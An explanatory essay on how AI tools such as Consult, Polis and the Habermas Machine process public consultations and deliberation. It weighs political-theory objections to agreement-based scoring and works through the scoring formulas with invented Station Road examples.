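# AI in public deliberation: do the platforms reward substantive disagreement or quotable consensus?

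## What AI does in public deliberation, and what quotability means

In public deliberation, members of the public discuss a policy question, give each other reasons, listen to the replies and try to reach a position that a government or another body can act on. Organisers now use AI to transcribe speech, translate, group similar opinions, screen for abuse, write summaries and draft common positions. Some systems also score each contribution, usually by measuring or predicting how many people agree with it, and participants, officials and journalists mostly read the contributions that score well.

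### Assemblies, town halls and consultations

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery learn about a public question, discuss it in small groups and make recommendations. In late 2024 the organisation Healthy Democracy wrote to 12,500 residents of Deschutes County, Oregon, and seated 30 of them. Over two weekends they produced 23 recommendations on youth homelessness, with approval above 77%, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The think tank DemocracyNext reports in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have taken place worldwide.

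A town hall is an open meeting, in person or online, where residents question officials or elected representatives. Anyone may come, so attendees tend to be the people with the strongest feelings. An online consultation is also open to anyone. A government publishes a proposal or a set of questions and collects written answers, votes or both.

Some processes combine these forms. In 2024 the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung paired a 120-person assembly with three online consultations on disinformation. Nearly 424,000 people took part. They voted over 1.5 million times and wrote some 3,300 contributions, counting both proposals and comments, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence*, the opening chapter of the same study. The average participant cast about three and a half votes and so voted on only a tiny part of what others had written. The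 rule for choosing which proposals to show people therefore also affected which ones could win support.

### Why organisers want AI

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among three democratic aims, which are political equality (every voice counts the same), participation by as many people as possible, and deliberation (people weigh an issue with care). An institution that secures two of them tends to lose the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each pair. Mass voting achieves equality and participation but doesn't require voters to deliberate. Online forums allow participation and deliberation, but organised interests can dominate them. Fishkin's own Deliberative Polls, which bring a random sample together for structured discussion, achieve equality and deliberation but are hard to extend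 to large populations. The hope is that AI could ease this conflict by running thousands of small discussions at once or condensing what thousands of people wrote.

The more ordinary reason to use AI is to save money. The OECD says a UK consultation that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months, and the government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of a single consultation at £100,000. The government's AI incubator therefore built Consult, a tool that finds themes in the responses and sorts the responses under them. Officials expect it to save about £20 million a year. The time saved is less clear. The OECD puts it at 75,000 hours, while Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reports that about 500 consultations a year take 75,000 days. Days is probably the right unit, since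 saving £20 million over 75,000 hours would mean analysts were paid about £267 an hour.

During a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the result, Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT. The tool's sorting agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison favours the tool because it could match either group, while the experts could match only each other. The 55% figure also shows how much experts differ over the same comments.

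### The tasks, and how common each one is

The OECD study covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts them into nine types of task. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief on the same research, gives the count for each type.

| Task | Cases out of 50 | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | 15 | Groups contributions, finds themes, summarises | Cambridge, UK: comments on neighbourhood design |
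| Virtual assistance | 9 | Answers residents' questions in a chat window | Bogotá's Chatico, available on WhatsApp |
| Translation | 8 | Lets people take part in their own language | Conference on the Future of Europe, 24 languages |
| Facilitation | 4 | Shares out speaking time, looks for common ground | Chile, 2021: online talks among 514 people |
| Moderation | 3 | Flags spam, hate speech and coordinated floods of comments | Office of the Slovak president |
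| Transcription | 3 | Turns speech into text, or text into speech | Lugano: about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
| Simulation | 3 | Pictures the results of a policy or event | New York: flood scenarios |
| Participation architecture | 3 | Maps opinions and identifies consensus | Finland, 2024: 18,000 people on the platform Polis |
| Information development | 2 | Drafts and adapts explanatory material | Swindon, UK: easy-to-read council documents |

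The OECD gathered these cases by desk research and warns that the figures do not generalise, so they are not a reliable estimate of worldwide use. It also notes that many tools do several of these jobs at once. Bertelsmann Stiftung helped to pay for the study. People Powered's *AI's opportunities for participation* used a different method and found a different order. It reviewed the features of 30 participation platforms in December 2024 and found translation the most common, ahead of sentiment analysis and topic clustering.

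The OECD's table has no separate rows for summarising, drafting and selecting. The OECD places summaries under sense-making, Polis under participation architecture, and the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts shared positions, under facilitation. Facilitation and participation architecture together make up seven cases. Fewer than seven may involve tools that search for agreement, because the Chilean facilitator's job was to distribute speaking time and encourage people to talk. But a sense-making tool also selects whenever officials read only its largest themes. The count therefore doesn't show how often a score picks the statements that represent a group.

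Proposals for using AI in citizens' assemblies go well beyond these existing uses. Researchers have identified eleven possible uses. Before the assembly meets, AI could group public suggestions for the agenda. While members learn about the topic, it could simplify the briefing material, suggest questions for experts, and answer members' own questions. During discussion, it could facilitate, measure the quality of the discussion, play devil's advocate, combine results from many tables, and draft consensus statements. Afterwards, it could help explain the outcome to the public. It could also translate at every stage.

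These uses differ in what they take away from participants. DemocracyNext believes that automatic transcription and translation take almost nothing away from participants' own skills, and that a first-pass summary takes away more but may be worth it. It thinks that handing over the work of making sense of a discussion destroys the good that the assembly exists to provide. Sense-making is also the largest category in the OECD's count. But in a written consultation, the software takes over reading that civil servants or consultants used to do, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. In an assembly, it would take over the members' own work.

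### One comment, from submission to final report

Suppose a town council asks whether to close Mill Street, its shopping street, to cars. A resident writes, "Close it from ten to four, but let carers park by the chemist. If you can't do both, leave it open." The last sentence sets a priority that could reverse the council's decision. Substantive disagreement is conflict of this kind, over reasons, priorities or concrete choices that would change a decision. The route below combines features that different platforms offer, and few real processes would use them all.

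A toxicity filter first estimates how likely the comment is to be hateful or inappropriate. Make.org, Your Priorities and Go Vocal all use such filters, and flagged comments typically go to a human administrator, according to Democracy Technologies' *The basic AI functionalities*. A polite comment about parking will pass, but the same point with an insult to the council may be held for review while other people's comments gather votes.

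On a voting platform, the comment then becomes a statement, a short text written by a participant or a model for participants to vote on. Software chooses which statements each visitor sees next. In a 2021 experiment on Madrid's participation platform, researchers used language software to suggest proposals that matched each person's interests. A rule like that would show the Mill Street comment to only some residents, and a statement that few people see gets few votes.

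After people vote, the software can sort those who voted alike into opinion groups. It may then compute a bridging score, which is high only when groups that usually disagree both support a statement. Drivers dislike the closure and cyclists dislike the exemption, so the resident's comment scores low with both groups and is left off any list of common ground, even though it contains a workable compromise.

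Nobody votes in a written consultation, so which points are kept depends on how responses are sorted into themes. Consult first finds the themes and then assigns responses to them. If the themes are "supports closure", "opposes closure" and "disabled access", the comment may be counted under the first and third, without its condition. The OECD reports that Consult had difficulty identifying missing themes. The resident's phrasing may matter too. According to Computer Weekly, the developers of CAT, another British consultation tool, warned that a language model may do worse on responses in poor English or slang.

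The number of responses under each theme now serves as a ranking, because readers short of time start with the largest themes. In Consult's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, officials also reviewed all 2,000 responses by hand. Differences between their sorting and the tool's had a "negligible" effect on the overall ranking of themes, according to Civil Service World. That result is reassuring about common themes, but much less so about points that only one person made.

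Officials can lose such points on a much larger scale. In October 2025, more than 11,000 people took part in the Canadian government's public consultation on its AI strategy, according to the industry ministry's web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* (ISED). They gave 64,600 responses to 26 questions, about six each, and officials used four language models to identify common themes. The law professor Michael Geist criticised what the government had left unsaid about the results in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026).

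Some systems then use a model to write several candidates for a consensus statement, which organisers present as the group's shared position because it scored high on agreement. A reward model, trained to predict how much a person will approve of a text, can then rank the candidates on each participant's behalf. The Habermas Machine treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election. A simulated jury is similarly a set of model predictions of how real participants would vote on statements they have not seen. The carers' parking space gets through the drafting stage only if the winning candidate mentions it.

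Finally, an official writes the report and chooses a few remarks to quote, and a local journalist repeats one of them in a headline. Even if no software is involved at this stage, a remark's wording still affects its chances of being quoted.

### Agreement, ambiguity and quotability

*Content-based Models of Quotation*, by MacLaughlin and Smith, offers a definition of that last advantage. A passage is quotable to the degree that later documents are likely to quote it directly. To measure this, they use software to compare a source text with a large body of later writing and find the stretches that recur. The software then divides the source into sentences, lines or verses and labels each one with the number of quotations that overlap it. The counts are very uneven. In a collection of about 11 million pages of American newspapers, the median verse of the King James Bible has five quotations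 and the most popular verse has 4,949.

As MacLaughlin and Smith point out, quotability also implies that a passage can carry meaning outside its original setting, and general wording appears to help. For civic statements, quotability is how likely people are to pick out a passage and repeat it out of context. This definition applies to civic statements more safely than the research's numerical results do, because the research drew on scripture, plays, novels and other established works. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the actual rankings, so a platform could not rely on a filter based on such a model to catch slogans.

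People often confuse quotability with broad agreement and with ambiguity. A statement has broad agreement when most participants support it, across the groups they usually divide into. It is ambiguous to the degree that readers disagree about what it would permit or require in particular cases. In the Mill Street example, a statement can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

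- **Broad agreement:** "The council should repaint the worn crossing outside Mill Street primary school before term starts in September." Nearly everyone would vote for it, everyone knows what it requires, and nobody will repeat it.
- **Ambiguity:** "The council should apply appropriate restrictions to through traffic in the Mill Street area, subject to reasonable exemptions." Drivers may read a ban into it and cyclists may read an excuse for doing nothing, so both vote against. No headline writer will want it either.
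- **Quotability:** "No cars on Mill Street: not on Sundays, not at night, not ever." The meaning is plain and half the town is opposed, but people will remember the line.

A statement can also have all three properties. "Mill Street belongs to all of us" would please drivers and cyclists and fit on a poster, but it wouldn't help the council decide what to do. The examples prove only that a statement can have some of these properties without the others. Only measurement can show how often they occur together in real statements. A high agreement score alone is not evidence that a statement is clear, or that it is empty.

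### Why a score can drift from its purpose

Software cannot directly observe whether a statement would help to settle a dispute, so organisers rely on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and usually choose agreement. The risk is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* gives Marilyn Strathern's familiar 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If residents write ten statements about Mill Street and vote on them, the council can learn something about what people want from strong support for the school crossing. If a model instead writes hundreds of versions of a statement about the closure, and organisers keep the one with the highest predicted approval, that version can win by finding a better compromise or by dropping the closing hours that half the town dislikes. Dropping the hours is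 usually the easier edit, and the score does not distinguish it from a better compromise.

Vague wording can lose votes as well as win them, as "appropriate restrictions" would on Mill Street, so Goodhart's law alone does not show whether real systems reward it. The open question is whether the scores organisers now use favour statements that settle something or statements that are merely pleasing and easy to repeat.

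## Political theory: whether agreement is the right thing to reward

Several political theorists hold that agreement is the wrong goal for deliberation, so even a perfectly accurate agreement score would reward the wrong thing. This objection is more basic than the problem described by Goodhart's law, which is that a score can drift away from a worthwhile goal.

A dispute over a bus lane can serve as a test. Suppose a council wants to turn one traffic lane of Station Road into a bus lane. Passengers say the buses are always late, and shopkeepers fear for their deliveries and passing trade. Residents vote on four statements (the percentages are invented):

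- **The slogan, 90% in favour:** "Station Road should work for everyone who uses it."
- **The timed lane, 75%:** "Run the bus lane from seven to ten in the morning, allow deliveries after that, and review it in six months."
- **The map of the dispute, 70%:** "We agree that the buses are late and that shops need deliveries. We disagree about whether the lane would cost the shops customers, and about how much lost trade faster buses would justify."
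- **The demand, 40%:** "Give the lane to buses day and night, for good."

An agreement score puts the slogan first, although the council can do nothing with it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against agreement scores has three premises:

1. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons, and the exchange can change what people want.
2. Tools that score agreement take what people want as given and search for a text that fits it.
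3. A text can fit what people want even if they have never heard each other's reasons.

If all three hold, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone deliberated. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández makes a similar argument about the Habermas Machine. He says its design has people form their preferences outside the deliberative process, whereas deliberation should give them room to reflect on what their preferences ought to be.

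**Deliberation can change what people want.** This is plausible, but people can also deliberate without changing their minds. A shopkeeper who listens to bus passengers for an hour and still opposes the bus lane has deliberated, while one who gives in because the chair wants to end the meeting has changed position without deliberating. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which is about AI assistants, similarly distinguishes revising a view for reasons from revising it to appease someone. About 70% of participants in Fishkin's deliberative polls change their views, according to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many did so for reasons. A checklist in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) sensibly includes both whether participants justify their claims and whether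 positions change, individually or collectively.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on BLOG@CACM, the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the philosophy of technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation builds trust, empathy and mutual respect as well as letting people exchange reasons, and that physical presence might be essential to its full benefits. On his account, the shopkeeper and the passengers find out what the other side values through the awkward moments between them. His argument for meeting in person is separate from the argument for exchanging reasons, which people can do by letter. Tessler and colleagues, who include developers of the Habermas Machine, accept that people who never meet may miss out on trust and empathy, but add that such people also feel less pressure to say what sounds acceptable. They also say that nobody yet knows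 whether personal contact is essential to a good proposal or to its lasting acceptance.

The tools take what people want as given when they score statements, as the Habermas Machine does in its simulated election. This is less true of the whole procedure. Participants criticise the winning statement, the machine revises it, and groups end up less divided than they began, so some preferences evidently changed.

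Palomo Hernández argues that the participants never argue with each other, so the shift must come from the machine imposing a potential agreement on them, not from argument among peers. That goes further than his evidence, which is the tool's published design rather than observations of its use. A group statement can carry reasons from one person to another. A shopkeeper might soften because she learns from it that the 8.15 bus takes nurses to the hospital, or because she sees where most people stand. A drop in division is compatible with either explanation.

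The premise fits voting platforms well, because people there react to one-line statements and may never see the reasoning behind them. It fits badly when an assembly argues for two weekends and only then uses software to draft its conclusions, because the preferences the software takes as given are already the product of deliberation.

Palomo Hernández makes a related criticism that applies to a 2022 predecessor, not the later system. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average expected agreement. The later system counts ranked ballots instead. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up strengths of approval, by contrast, assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's. But counting ballots takes no more account of reflection than averaging does.

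People can approve of a text because it fits preferences they have never examined. Three hundred people could each approve a slogan in five seconds. Conversely, a meeting may split evenly after a good discussion, with each side able to explain the other's reasons fairly, and it would count as a failure if judged by its agreement score.

The argument succeeds, but it shows only that a high score is not proof that anyone deliberated. To conclude that organisers should not reward high scores, a critic must also assume that the score ought to reward deliberation and not a useful product. A council that must decide about Station Road by March could reasonably prefer the timed lane to an excellent discussion that produces no proposal. Most of the disagreement between the critics and the defenders is over this unstated assumption.

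### What the critics say about Habermas

The machine's designers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). They say he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree in the public sphere, the open discussion of public affairs outside government.

*AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a post on a blog about Habermas and John Rawls, replies that that claim appears in neither the book the designers cite nor any other work by Habermas. According to the post, Habermas thought that political conflicts over interests or values often end in a fair compromise or a majority vote, and sometimes in no solution acceptable to everyone. He also located political agreement in institutions, above all parliament, and expected continuous dissent in the public sphere. In the book the designers cite, he does write that people engaged in certain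 kinds of argument must suppose that agreement is possible in principle, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough". But this assumption does not imply anything about how an actual argument will end.

Palomo Hernández builds on the same distinction. Anyone who argues with the shopkeeper in good faith treats her as someone a good reason could persuade, and is open to being persuaded in return. On this reading, Habermas requires that openness but does not require the two of them to reach agreement, and in a 2022 article he even called consensus "unattainable". It follows that any outcome must stay open to later challenge, because it may be mistaken, and that participants must be able to challenge the procedure itself. Palomo Hernández finds that the Habermas Machine meets neither requirement, and says that its design does not allow a group to finish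 by reporting that its positions are irreconcilable.

The critics disagree with each other more than their shared target suggests. Sætra reads Habermas as a theorist of rational consensus and says the field has since moved on to models that allow more pluralism and conflict. In effect, he accepts the designers' reading of Habermas but finds the theory dated. Palomo Hernández thinks the theory is sound and that the designers misread it. Both make the same practical complaint, that finding common ground is only part of deliberation.

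Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is milder. He describes his remarks as constructive and says AI can benefit deliberation, but he sees problems with a consensus generator: what sort of agreement it produces, whether it includes everyone morally concerned, and what idea of rationality it assumes. He worries more about people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani also credits Volpe with the view that, for Habermas, consensus is a precondition of a certain kind of discourse and not its goal, which would put Volpe close to Palomo Hernández.

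In a joint article from 2025, Oleart and Palomo Hernández shift the complaint from theory to political economy. As Zaghouani summarises them, they think that treating democracy's problems as technical faults takes conflict out of politics and bypasses intermediaries. The relevant intermediaries are bodies such as parties and unions, through which people act together. If they are right, a better scoring rule would not help Station Road much, because approving a statement does not give passengers an organisation through which to press the council again next year. This is a serious point about where power lies, but it also applies to paper surveys and many citizens' assemblies, and it does not help an organiser choose between two scores.

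The designers' reading of Habermas has some support. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, sets out Habermas's discourse principle, under which a norm is valid only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone affected "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". Approval is central to that principle, but it must come from people who take part in the argument. In its first round, the machine predicts approval from opinions that people wrote before reading anyone else's.

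Monti also explains Habermas's contrast between communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, and strategic action, which chooses the means to a fixed end. Searching dozens of drafts for the one with the highest predicted approval looks strategic. But a human mediator who looks for a clause both sides will sign does much the same, and few people would say that betrays the discussion.

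Habermas himself objected in April 2025. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) also says that DeepMind used the name without his approval. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. The episode is awkward for the company, but the tool could still be useful despite its bad name.

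### The case for agreeing without settling the reasons

Tessler and colleagues do not claim that agreement proves deliberation. They borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. For example, a shopkeeper can accept that the buses are late so that the discussion can move on to what to do about it. The resulting statement is a proposal that participants may criticise, amend or reject, and it prepares the way for a vote or a negotiation.

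They also say that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Following the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, they call this economising on disagreement, which means narrowing a quarrel to the points in dispute. The map of the Station Road dispute takes this form. This partly answers the charge that the machine needs agreement to work, but it describes what such a system could write. The statements in the published experiments took the form "We believe", and a rule that picks the most widely endorsed text does not particularly reward the drafting model for mentioning Y.

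The same paper acknowledges that expanding the procedure to very large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It found the statements informative in small groups but warns that this may not carry over. So something like the slogan might well win once thousands of people take part.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a stronger defence of agreement, which predates these tools. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the theory that would justify it. Judges with opposed philosophies, for example, can sign the same ruling. On Station Road, a passenger supports the timed lane because public transport cuts pollution, while a shopkeeper supports it because her deliveries come at eleven and she expects something worse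 if it fails. They can reach a decision without converting each other or giving up deep convictions.

Agreement of this sort has practical value, which is left out of a theory that counts only shared reasons. But it is less useful when a new question comes up. If a taxi firm asks in the spring for access to the lane, people who agreed only on the lane's hours have to start the argument again, because they have not agreed on a purpose from which to work out an answer.

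Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people endorse an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Makers of constitutions do this when they guarantee free speech without settling what counts as speech. Such vagueness can be sensible because it lets a process continue and leaves the details to people who will know more later. The slogan about Station Road is an agreement of this kind, but it serves the council poorly because the council wanted to know the details.

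It is therefore useful to distinguish statements that omit reasons from statements that omit actions. The timed lane proposal includes no reason to want it, but makes clear what will happen at half past nine on a Tuesday. The slogan leaves that unclear. An agreement score doesn't distinguish between these omissions, and rewards either kind of statement if people vote for it. Even the 75% for the timed lane is hard to interpret, since a "yes" could reflect consensus, compromise or acquiescence to difference, which *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* lists as separate kinds of agreement.

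### Agreeing about the disagreement

Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek, two theorists of deliberative democracy, proposed a standard that requires no agreement on what to do. They call it meta-consensus. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) sets out the three kinds they distinguished in 2007, which on Station Road would look like this:

- **Normative meta-consensus** is agreement on which values are legitimate. Both sides accept that punctual buses and surviving shops are proper things to care about, although they rank them differently.
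- **Epistemic meta-consensus** is agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant. Passengers grant that the lane might reduce trade, and shopkeepers grant that it might speed up the buses, even if each side doubts the size of the effect.
- **Preference meta-consensus** is agreement on which options are open. Everyone accepts that the choice lies between a permanent lane, a timed lane and no lane.

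*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the aim as a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations lead to people's preferences. Participants can then disagree sharply about what should happen while understanding why they disagree. The paper argues that this is a better goal than consensus for questions with no verifiable answer, such as migration or climate policy. Tessler and colleagues use the same word to mean accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair. Either is possible without the other. Shopkeepers could respect a fair vote without understanding the passengers, or understand the passengers and still reject a rigged vote.

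Meta-consensus can also be empty. "All these concerns are legitimate" is as easy to approve as the slogan, and says as little. The standard is meaningful only if people can see how a concern leads to a position. For instance, they might learn that a shopkeeper opposes the permanent lane because she expects to lose customers, and would accept it if a trial proved her wrong.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that any shared account of a conflict can be neutral. In her agonistic theory of democracy, conflict is a permanent part of politics, and every consensus leaves somebody out. She thinks democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. By her standard, the demand for a permanent lane is valuable even though 60% of voters reject it, because it gives people a clear alternative to support or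 oppose. She would also be suspicious of the list of three options, because somebody decided not to include closing the road to cars or making the buses free.

That suspicion applies to the Habermas Machine experiments. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers had a language model generate the questions from examples they had written, then removed any they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. He objects that this leaves what counts as political to a few people and a model. But he concedes that the choice of questions is not strictly part of the machine, which could work just as well on topics that participants pick themselves.

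Mouffe's theory is a weaker guide to what happens after people have aired their conflict. The council still has to decide whether to paint the road, and open conflict tends to favour whoever is already organised. People can also want conflict kept in view without accepting the whole theory. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* finds that Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls, none of them agonists, share a commitment to keeping genuine conflicts of value visible. Palomo Hernández, following the political theorist Patchen Markell, treats Habermas and Mouffe as complementary, because an agreement that nobody may contest would fail Habermas's own test.

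### What a score of substantive disagreement would have to detect

Taken together, these standards call for several kinds of evidence, and a count of approvals supplies little of it.

| What the score would have to detect | Evidence on Station Road |
|---|---|
| A choice that would change the decision | Readers give the same answer when asked whether a van may unload at nine |
| The type of disagreement | Each side's reasons, sorted into values, beliefs and options |
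| A fair account of each side | Shopkeepers approve the description of shopkeepers' reasons, and passengers that of passengers' |
| Changes of mind, and the reasons for them | Views and reasons recorded before and after the discussion |
| Missing options | Proposals that residents raised but never got to vote on |

Two of these rows need data that most voting tools do not collect. A single round of votes cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, and a tally of votes on the listed options does not cover the options that never reached the list. Sorting reasons into values and beliefs takes judgement, and people will dispute the results, because a statement like "the lane will kill the high street" is both a forecast and a protest.

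In the row on fair accounts, agreement has a different role. When residents vote on "Do you support this?", the map of the dispute loses to the slogan by 20 points. If the question were "Does this describe what we disagree about?", the map could win easily, because the slogan doesn't describe the disagreement. Software could then still look for high approval across opposing groups, but for a text that describes their conflict. The critics object to rewarding support for a position as if it were proof of deliberation, and that objection doesn't apply to this use of votes.

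Zaghouani proposes a drafting rule that would partly achieve this. Every candidate statement would have to represent the major clusters of opinion, include at least one minority critique, and list the remaining value conflicts in a "tension" line. The score would still count endorsement, but it would also add points for covering different groups and subtract points for leaving out important criticisms. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for these weights before the discussion starts. Because the rule measures coverage by how similar a statement's clauses are to what participants wrote, a clause that mentions deliveries may score well even if it drops the condition that made the shopkeepers agree.

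Goodhart's law would also apply to a disagreement score. If organisers rewarded conflict as such, a model could meet the target by exaggerating a minor difference or inventing one. Counting only disagreements whose outcome would change the decision guards against this better than any measure of how divided people are. Residents may be bitterly split over the colour of the new bus shelters, but the council's decision about the lane would be the same whichever side won.

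## The scoring rules on paper: what each one favours

The scores organisers use today are much simpler than a test for substantive disagreement. They are short formulas, so anyone can find out what they favour by applying them to made-up votes.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, an open-source platform begun in 2012, has the best-documented scoring rule. Participants can agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to the answers.

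Polis first puts the votes in a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a Taiwanese conversation about ride-hailing apps voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 statements, or about 5%. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement, and it leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

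The next step is principal component analysis, a standard way to compress a large table. It finds the directions along which participants differ most, and Polis keeps the top two. Each person's row of votes becomes a point on a flat map, where people who vote alike land close together. On Station Road, if passengers and shopkeepers disagree about most of the bus statements, the main direction will run from one camp to the other. People who vote on few statements would otherwise land near the middle, because their rows consist mostly of averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number the person voted on. Somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far out.

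Polis then uses k-means clustering to find opinion groups on this map. The method places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. To save computing time, Polis first forms 100 small clusters, then combines them into two to five groups. It picks the number of groups that separates them best, judged by how close people are to their own group compared with the others. Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row, which stops the display from flickering.

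For each group *g* and statement *s*, the software estimates an agreement rate:

P(g, s) = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of all votes)

Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes pulls the estimated agreement rate towards one half when there are few votes. Five agreements out of five votes give 0.86, while 90 out of 100 give 0.89. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimated rate.

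The consensus score is the product of these rates across all the groups:

C(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × … × P(K, s)

The 2021 paper calls this group-aware consensus, and Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) call it group-informed consensus in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*. A low rate in one group lowers the product however large the other groups are. The product also tends to fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with a rate of 0.9 in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. *Community by Design* (2025) says the product "captures a crucial goal" but calls it largely ad hoc, meaning that no theory explains why Polis should multiply the rates rather than combine them another way.

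Besides consensus, Polis reports statements that are typical of one group. It finds them by dividing the agreement rate inside the group by the rate outside it, and gives more weight to differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. If 95% of passengers and 15% of shopkeepers support a statement, its ratio is 6.3, whereas a statement that both groups support equally has a ratio of 1. An organiser who reads only the consensus list therefore misses the conflict that the full report shows.

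None of these steps uses the words of a statement. Small and colleagues point out that the method would work just as well on pictures or audio. Vagueness therefore affects a statement's score in Polis only if it changes how people vote.

### Which statements people get to see

With so few votes per person, the order of display matters. Polis draws the next statement at random, but gives some statements better odds than others, according to this formula:

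Priority(s) = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated agreement rate among all participants, S is the share who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E, the extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a participant would land if they agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor favours new statements, falling from 9 for a statement with no votes to 2 after fifteen.

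The first factor favours popular statements. Other things being equal, a statement with 90% agreement is 3.24 times as likely to come up as one with 50%. But extremity favours divisive statements, because votes on them help to place people on the map. Leaving passes and newness aside, a statement with 50% agreement and an extremity of 1 has a priority of 1, compared with 0.81 for a statement with 90% agreement and no extremity. The order of display is therefore less biased towards agreement than the consensus score. Small and colleagues call their routing formula "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic", and say they have not yet worked out how much weight each factor deserves.

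### One statement at a time

The simplest alternative to the product is average approval, the share of all voters who agree. Another is max-min agreement, which organisers have used on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. It scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, so with two groups, A and B, the score is min(pA, pB). Dong, Thorburn and colleagues report in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) that the minimum closely tracks the product in real Polis data.

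Here are three of the Station Road statements again, with new invented figures for two equally large groups.

| Statement | Passengers | Shopkeepers | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan: "Station Road should work for everyone who uses it" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Timed bus lane, with deliveries after ten | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Bus lane day and night, for good | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

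All three rules rank the slogan first because it has more support than the timed lane in both groups. Any score that depends only on the two groups' agreement, and rises with each, will give the same order, whatever the weights and whether it averages or multiplies. A rule could rank the timed lane first only if it used other information, such as whether the statement would settle what happens at half past nine.

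The product and the minimum sometimes rank statements differently. A statement with 0.99 among passengers and 0.56 among shopkeepers would beat the timed lane on the product, by 0.554 to 0.546, but lose on the minimum. This is because very high support in one group can make up for weaker support in another when the scores are multiplied.

Both rules also penalise specific proposals more heavily as the number of groups grows. If taxi drivers form a third group and only 30% of them accept the timed lane, its minimum falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Unlike the slogan, a concrete measure usually leaves somebody worse off, and the more finely an organiser divides the population, the more likely those people are to have a group of their own.

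Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts, takes a different approach. It publishes a note only if people on both sides of the political spectrum find it helpful, and it works out the sides from the votes. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give the model for how person *p* votes on statement *s*:

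predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is how much more or less agreeable this person is. The two *f* terms are the positions of the person and the statement along the main line of conflict. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted vote goes up. The remaining term, i_s, is the note intercept, the support a statement has regardless of side. The software finds the values that best fit the recorded votes, with a penalty on large values, and uses the note intercept as the bridging score.

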